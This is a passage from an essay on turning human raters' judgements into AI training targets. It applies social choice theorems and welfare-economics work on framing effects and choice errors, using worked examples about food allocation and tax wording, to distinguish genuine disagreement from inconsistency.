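The defence must therefore rest on the reasons for the rule. If A and B are the only options, Kenneth May's 1952 theorem supports A, because it shows that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when someone switches their vote to an option. An argument for B could appeal to what people stand to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total utility is highest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. If the raters are also recipients, and the two would each lose 2 units of utility under A while the three would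 each lose 1 under B, the weighted vote favours B by 4 to 3.

These arguments conflict, but neither requires showing that a rater was wrong. The two raters who lose a majority vote can accept the procedure as fair and still think A is the worse allocation. A developer who corrects a rater's answer, however, makes a claim about that rater's own judgement, which the rater may be better placed to assess.

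Outvoting someone can still amount to overriding them if the decision was theirs alone. The economist Amartya Sen argued that each person should have the final say over some matters, such as which side they sleep on. In the food case, a household might have the final say over whether it accepts tinned fish. Sen proved that if a rule respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, it can't avoid cycles for every combination of rankings. How to divide food between neighbourhoods is rarely one person's decision, so a vote on it doesn't normally override anyone in this sense.

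A new rule may also change what people say next time. If the three total-maximisers learn that the developer uses the Borda count, they can pretend to rank C above B. B's wins then fall from 7 to 4, and A comes first with 6. Other voting rules have this problem too. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner and can pick at least three different options, then either it is a dictatorship or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting.

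### No rule escapes every cost

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a collective preference. With at least two people and at least three options, no such rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
2. Ordering: the collective preference is always complete and transitive.
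3. Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective preference between x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering, which it violates when the three raters produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces an order but violates independence. Suppose the two raters who favour the worst-off recipient move C below A, so that they now rank B, A, C. Nobody has changed their ranking of A against B, but B's lead of 7 to 6 becomes an 8 to 7 lead for A.

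Another way out is to give up universal domain. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur if we can place the options on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The charity's three food plans fit on such a line in the order A, B, C, so they produced no cycle. The three allocations that form a cycle don't fit on such a line, because each of them is somebody's last choice and nobody on such a line can rank the middle option last.

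Discussion may lead people to see a question along a single dimension, and evidence from deliberative polls is consistent with this. But it does so by changing people's preferences, which goes beyond repairing the aggregation rule. Discussion is easier to defend than flipping people's answers for them, because the participants make the changes themselves.

A developer can also collect more than rankings. Arrow treated comparisons between different people's welfare as meaningless. If we can compare how much each person gains or loses, adding up those gains and losses satisfies the equivalents of all five conditions, but someone has to defend the comparisons.

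The theorem also applies to one person who ranks options by several criteria. A rater who gave one vote each to the total, the lowest share and the gap would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as the three raters do as a group. To remove this cycle, someone has to choose a rule for combining the rater's concerns, which has the same drawbacks as choosing one for the group. The two cases differ in who should choose the rule. None of the three raters is entitled to choose for the other two, so the charity has to choose a procedure for all of them. A single rater can decide how to weigh their own concerns, so a developer who does it for them needs a special reason.

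### Whether a group must be consistent

Arrow's ordering condition requires a group to be as consistent as a rational person. The economist Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, thought this was the wrong requirement. He wrote that voting and markets rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (reprinted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day…*). He and Gordon Tullock later developed this point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, arguing that only individuals choose and that a group decision is whatever results when a rule combines their choices. They saw no reason to expect these results to have a rational order, or to think such an order desirable.

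On this view, the cycle among the three raters isn't a defect, and Buchanan even saw an advantage in it. In a later passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, he asked whether rotating the outcomes would be preferable, since a minority in one round could join the majority in the next. If the charity divided food every week, a majority could replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A, and each rater would get their first choice one week in three.

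This is less comforting for the two raters in the five-person group, who lose every week because A always beats both rivals. Rotation also requires repeated decisions, but a developer who trains one fixed ranking into a model decides once for every later case.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups that act should be consistent. Robert Sugden notes in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their book *Group Agency*, that the aggregation of judgements is central to their account. They start from a difficulty called the discursive dilemma, which we can illustrate with the charity. Suppose three raters agree that it should send an extra delivery to Far if Far's need is urgent and a van is free, and not otherwise.

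| Rater | Far's need is urgent | A van is free | Send the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for sending the delivery and still votes against sending it. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that any group that declares purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by requiring the group's judgements as a whole to be consistent. For example, the charity could put only the first two questions to a vote and let the answers settle the third. It would then send a delivery that two of the three raters opposed, without changing anyone's answer.

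Each argument seems right about the cases it fits best. People who fill in a survey for pay have no common purpose and don't act together, so there is no reason to require their pooled preferences to be transitive. The charity does act, and so does an AI system that assigns deliveries for it. Donors would have good reason to distrust a system that reported an urgent need and a free van but didn't send the van. The developer therefore has to make the system coherent, but can do so without altering the raters' answers to suggest that they agreed. A weekly rotation is also coherent if the charity adopts it as its policy.

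### When one person's answers conflict

With a single person, there is no question of fairness between raters. Thoma (2020) describes a problem for economists who want to avoid paternalism, which is that people's choices change with context even when the change doesn't seem relevant. The Schelling effect is an example, because a rater's view of the same sum depends on whether the form calls it a reduction or a surcharge.

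Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule that ranks option x above option y only if a person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that anyone deciding on their behalf should treat as irrelevant. Where the person's choices conflict, the rule does not rank the options.

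Suppose a rater judges three tax schedules. In all three, having children changes a poor couple's tax by $1,000. It changes a rich couple's tax by $1,000 in the first schedule, $3,000 in the second and $6,000 in the third.

| Wording | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction for parents | $1,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Surcharge on the childless | $3,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |

The rater prefers $3,000 to $6,000 under both wordings, so a developer can rely on that preference and rule out $6,000 when $3,000 is available, even though the rater shows the Schelling effect. The rater's ranking of $1,000 depends on the wording, and Bernheim and Rangel would leave it unresolved.

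The method requires deciding what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. The wording of a rater's form affects only how that rater chooses, so it would not carry over to another decision-maker. The delivery history would carry over, because if Near got the last delivery, that is true whoever decides. A rater who alternates between neighbourhoods is therefore choosing between different options each time, and there is no conflict to correct.

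They also allow a developer to exclude some choices. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because they overlooked something or forecast the consequences wrongly. It is a mistake if it also conflicts with choices that aren't suspect. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into traffic from the right. In the tax case, a rater might think a rich childless couple pays $36,000, by adding the $3,000 surcharge to a $33,000 bill that already includes it. The developer would then have grounds for excluding that answer. But if the rater states every bill correctly under both wordings, the developer has no grounds under this test for excluding either answer.

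### The criticism of an inner rational self

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise attempts to work out what people would have preferred if they had made no errors of reasoning. They argue that such attempts treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

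One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong.

They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise has the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe. Joe chooses whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health and pleasure at stake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following the same inclination as Joe.

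A SuperReasoner subject to the Schelling effect would notice at once that the reduction and the surcharge are the same sum, so he could not believe that it is both too large for the rich and too large for the poor. But he couldn't work out from the arithmetic which belief to drop, and he might still feel inclined to believe both.

This criticism is more damaging to people who claim to recover true preferences than to Bernheim and Rangel, who base their method on choices and accept that conflicts may remain. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear. For example, a household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. The two sides are closest when a person has a fact wrong, and further apart when Bernheim and Rangel let a choice count as provisionally suspect because reasonable people agree that the situation made clear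 thinking difficult.

### Testing whether a choice was improvable

More recent work tests how well researchers can detect such errors. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would have chosen differently. They compared three tests for detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

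In a typical task, people chose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. A parallel task without risk offered $14 or "0.5 × $30", so the second option was objectively better. The first test of understanding asked people to fill in a table with the chance and payment for each outcome. They made errors in 11% of the tables for risky tasks. People chose the safe option 75% of the time when their tables were correct and 67% of the time when the tables contained errors, so such errors do not explain people's caution. But the test missed a substantial share of the objectively wrong choices in the tasks without risk.

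The other two tests count more choices as errors. One treats low confidence as a sign of a poor decision. The other treats a pattern of choices as an error if it also appears in tasks that have a right answer. The two tests gave contradictory results, because the matching patterns implied that cautious choices could be improved, while the confidence ratings implied that choices that showed no caution could be. Low confidence often meant that people were nearly indifferent, were unsure what they valued or feared bad luck. Most of the matching patterns disappeared when people understood that the tasks with a right answer involved no risk.

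Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse for a test to flag a sound choice as a mistake than to miss a real mistake, because a flagged choice no longer counts as evidence of what the person values, whereas a second test may still catch a missed mistake. They also doubt that evidence could prove a mistake about values. If someone knows every health effect of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further facts could prove them wrong.

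In the tax case, researchers would run the first test by asking raters to write down each couple's bill before judging it. They could justifiably set an answer aside if the bill was wrong, but not because the rater lacked confidence, since someone torn between helping children and taxing the rich has good reason to feel unsure. For the third test, researchers could pay people to identify which of two schedules leaves a poor couple with more money, and present the question in both wordings. If the wording caused errors there, it might also be confusing people in the original questions, but the researchers would first have to check that people understood the new task.

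### Returning the conflict to the person

The developer can instead show the rater both answers and ask what to do with them. Infante and colleagues recount how the statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violated his own theory of rational choice.

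Savage then pictured both problems as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he chose. On the other 11, he could choose between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his choice in the second problem and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they point out that Savage had made a third choice and let it overrule one of the first two. A different sequence of thoughts might have led him to a different conclusion. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that a choice between one's own choices is another choice in another context, and that if it conflicts with a further one, there is no logical place to stop.

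This is a good objection if the purpose is to discover a preference that existed all along, but it matters less if the purpose is to let the rater decide. A rater who sees the conflict and settles it has taken responsibility for the result, even if they could reasonably have settled it differently. The developer should record the result as the rater's decision on that date.

For the Schelling effect, the developer could show the rater the four tax bills, explain that both wordings describe them, and offer four responses: keep the first answer, keep the second, explain why the wording matters, or leave the conflict unresolved. Without the last option, some raters would have to invent a view. The developer should also randomize the order of the two wordings, because if raters usually keep whichever answer they see first, their final choice is itself a framing effect.

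### What each misdiagnosis costs

Suppose 500 raters compare A with B and split in the same proportion as the five, so that 300 maximise the total and choose A, while 200 favour the worst-off recipient and choose B. A developer who mistakes this disagreement for error might assume that one allocation is objectively better and that each rater has an independent 60% chance of identifying it. This is the setting of Condorcet's jury theorem, in which larger groups are more reliable. Starting from even odds, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. With a lead of 100 votes, the odds for A are 1.5^100, or about 400 million billion to one.

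Among the original five raters, the same calculation gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. Collecting more answers has made the developer almost certain, even though the number of people who object has grown from 2 to 200. A developer who recognised the disagreement might still choose A, but would know that 40% of raters opposed it and could consider alternating the two allocations. The developer treats the minority's principle as noise, but genuine errors would tend to come from different raters on each question, whereas here the same 200 people lose whenever one allocation has the larger total and the other has the higher lowest share.

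The opposite misdiagnosis treats a framing effect as disagreement. Suppose 1,000 raters each receive one version of the tax question at random. Whatever the wording, 300 would say that the sum is too large for the rich and 300 that it is too large for the poor. The other 400 would say "too large for the rich" about a reduction and "too large for the poor" about a surcharge. The expected answers are:

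| Forms sent out | Too large for the rich | Too large for the poor |
|---|---|---|
| 800 reduction, 200 surcharge | 620 | 380 |
| 500 of each | 500 | 500 |
| 200 reduction, 800 surcharge | 380 | 620 |

A developer who assumes that every answer reflects a settled view will find a clear majority in the first row and the opposite majority in the last. The training target then depends on how many copies of each form went out. If the training data include the wording, the model may learn to change its answer to match it. An official who wanted to cut tax relief for rich parents could get support by asking about a "reduction", and one who wanted to increase it could ask about a "surcharge".

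### When both causes are present

That pool contains both steady disagreement and individual reversals, which need different treatment. If the developer shows every rater both wordings and links the answers, it can tell the three groups apart, except where raters make mistakes. The 600 steady raters disagree with one another, so their answers should stand and the developer needs a fair rule for combining them. Before combining any answers, the developer should return the conflicting ones to the 400 raters who follow the wording, so they can reconsider them. Arrow's framework, like most voting rules, starts from complete and consistent individual rankings, which these 400 don't yet have.

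Until the 400 raters respond, support for "too large for the rich" could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Suppose 250 of them settle on that view, 100 settle on the opposite view and 50 leave the conflict unresolved. The count is then 550 to 400, and the remaining 50 can't change the majority. The developer has reached this result without deciding for any rater which of their answers was the mistake.

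### When the data cannot settle the cause

Often the developer has only the pooled answers and can't contact the raters again. Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking whether a conclusion holds both with and without doubtful choices. A developer can similarly work out the target under each plausible reading of the reversal. If the same option wins under every reading, the developer doesn't need to settle the cause to set the target. The check is simpler when each rater's answers to the two wordings are linked. If more than half of all raters pick the same option under both wordings, that option keeps its majority however the others resolve their conflicts.

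When the readings lead to different targets, the developer should leave the answers as they are, since deleting or flipping one requires evidence of a mistake. This choice also leaves any framing effect in the data, so it isn't neutral. Giving both wordings equal weight at least prevents the number of forms using each wording from deciding the outcome. In the tax example, equal weighting gives 500 answers on each side, which fairly represents a pool with no settled majority.

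A system that has to act anyway needs some convention. Infante and colleagues accept this and call it regularisation. For example, an economist who models where people live and work has to assign one home to a person with two addresses, but needn't claim that it is their true home. Similarly, the developer could adopt raters' judgements of the final tax bills, presented without mentioning a reduction or a surcharge. There is no special reason to think this third presentation reveals what raters really think, and McCaffery and Baron found that even the layout of a table affects judgements. The developer should therefore describe the convention as the developer's own choice and keep the original answers, so that someone who can ask the raters later can replace it.
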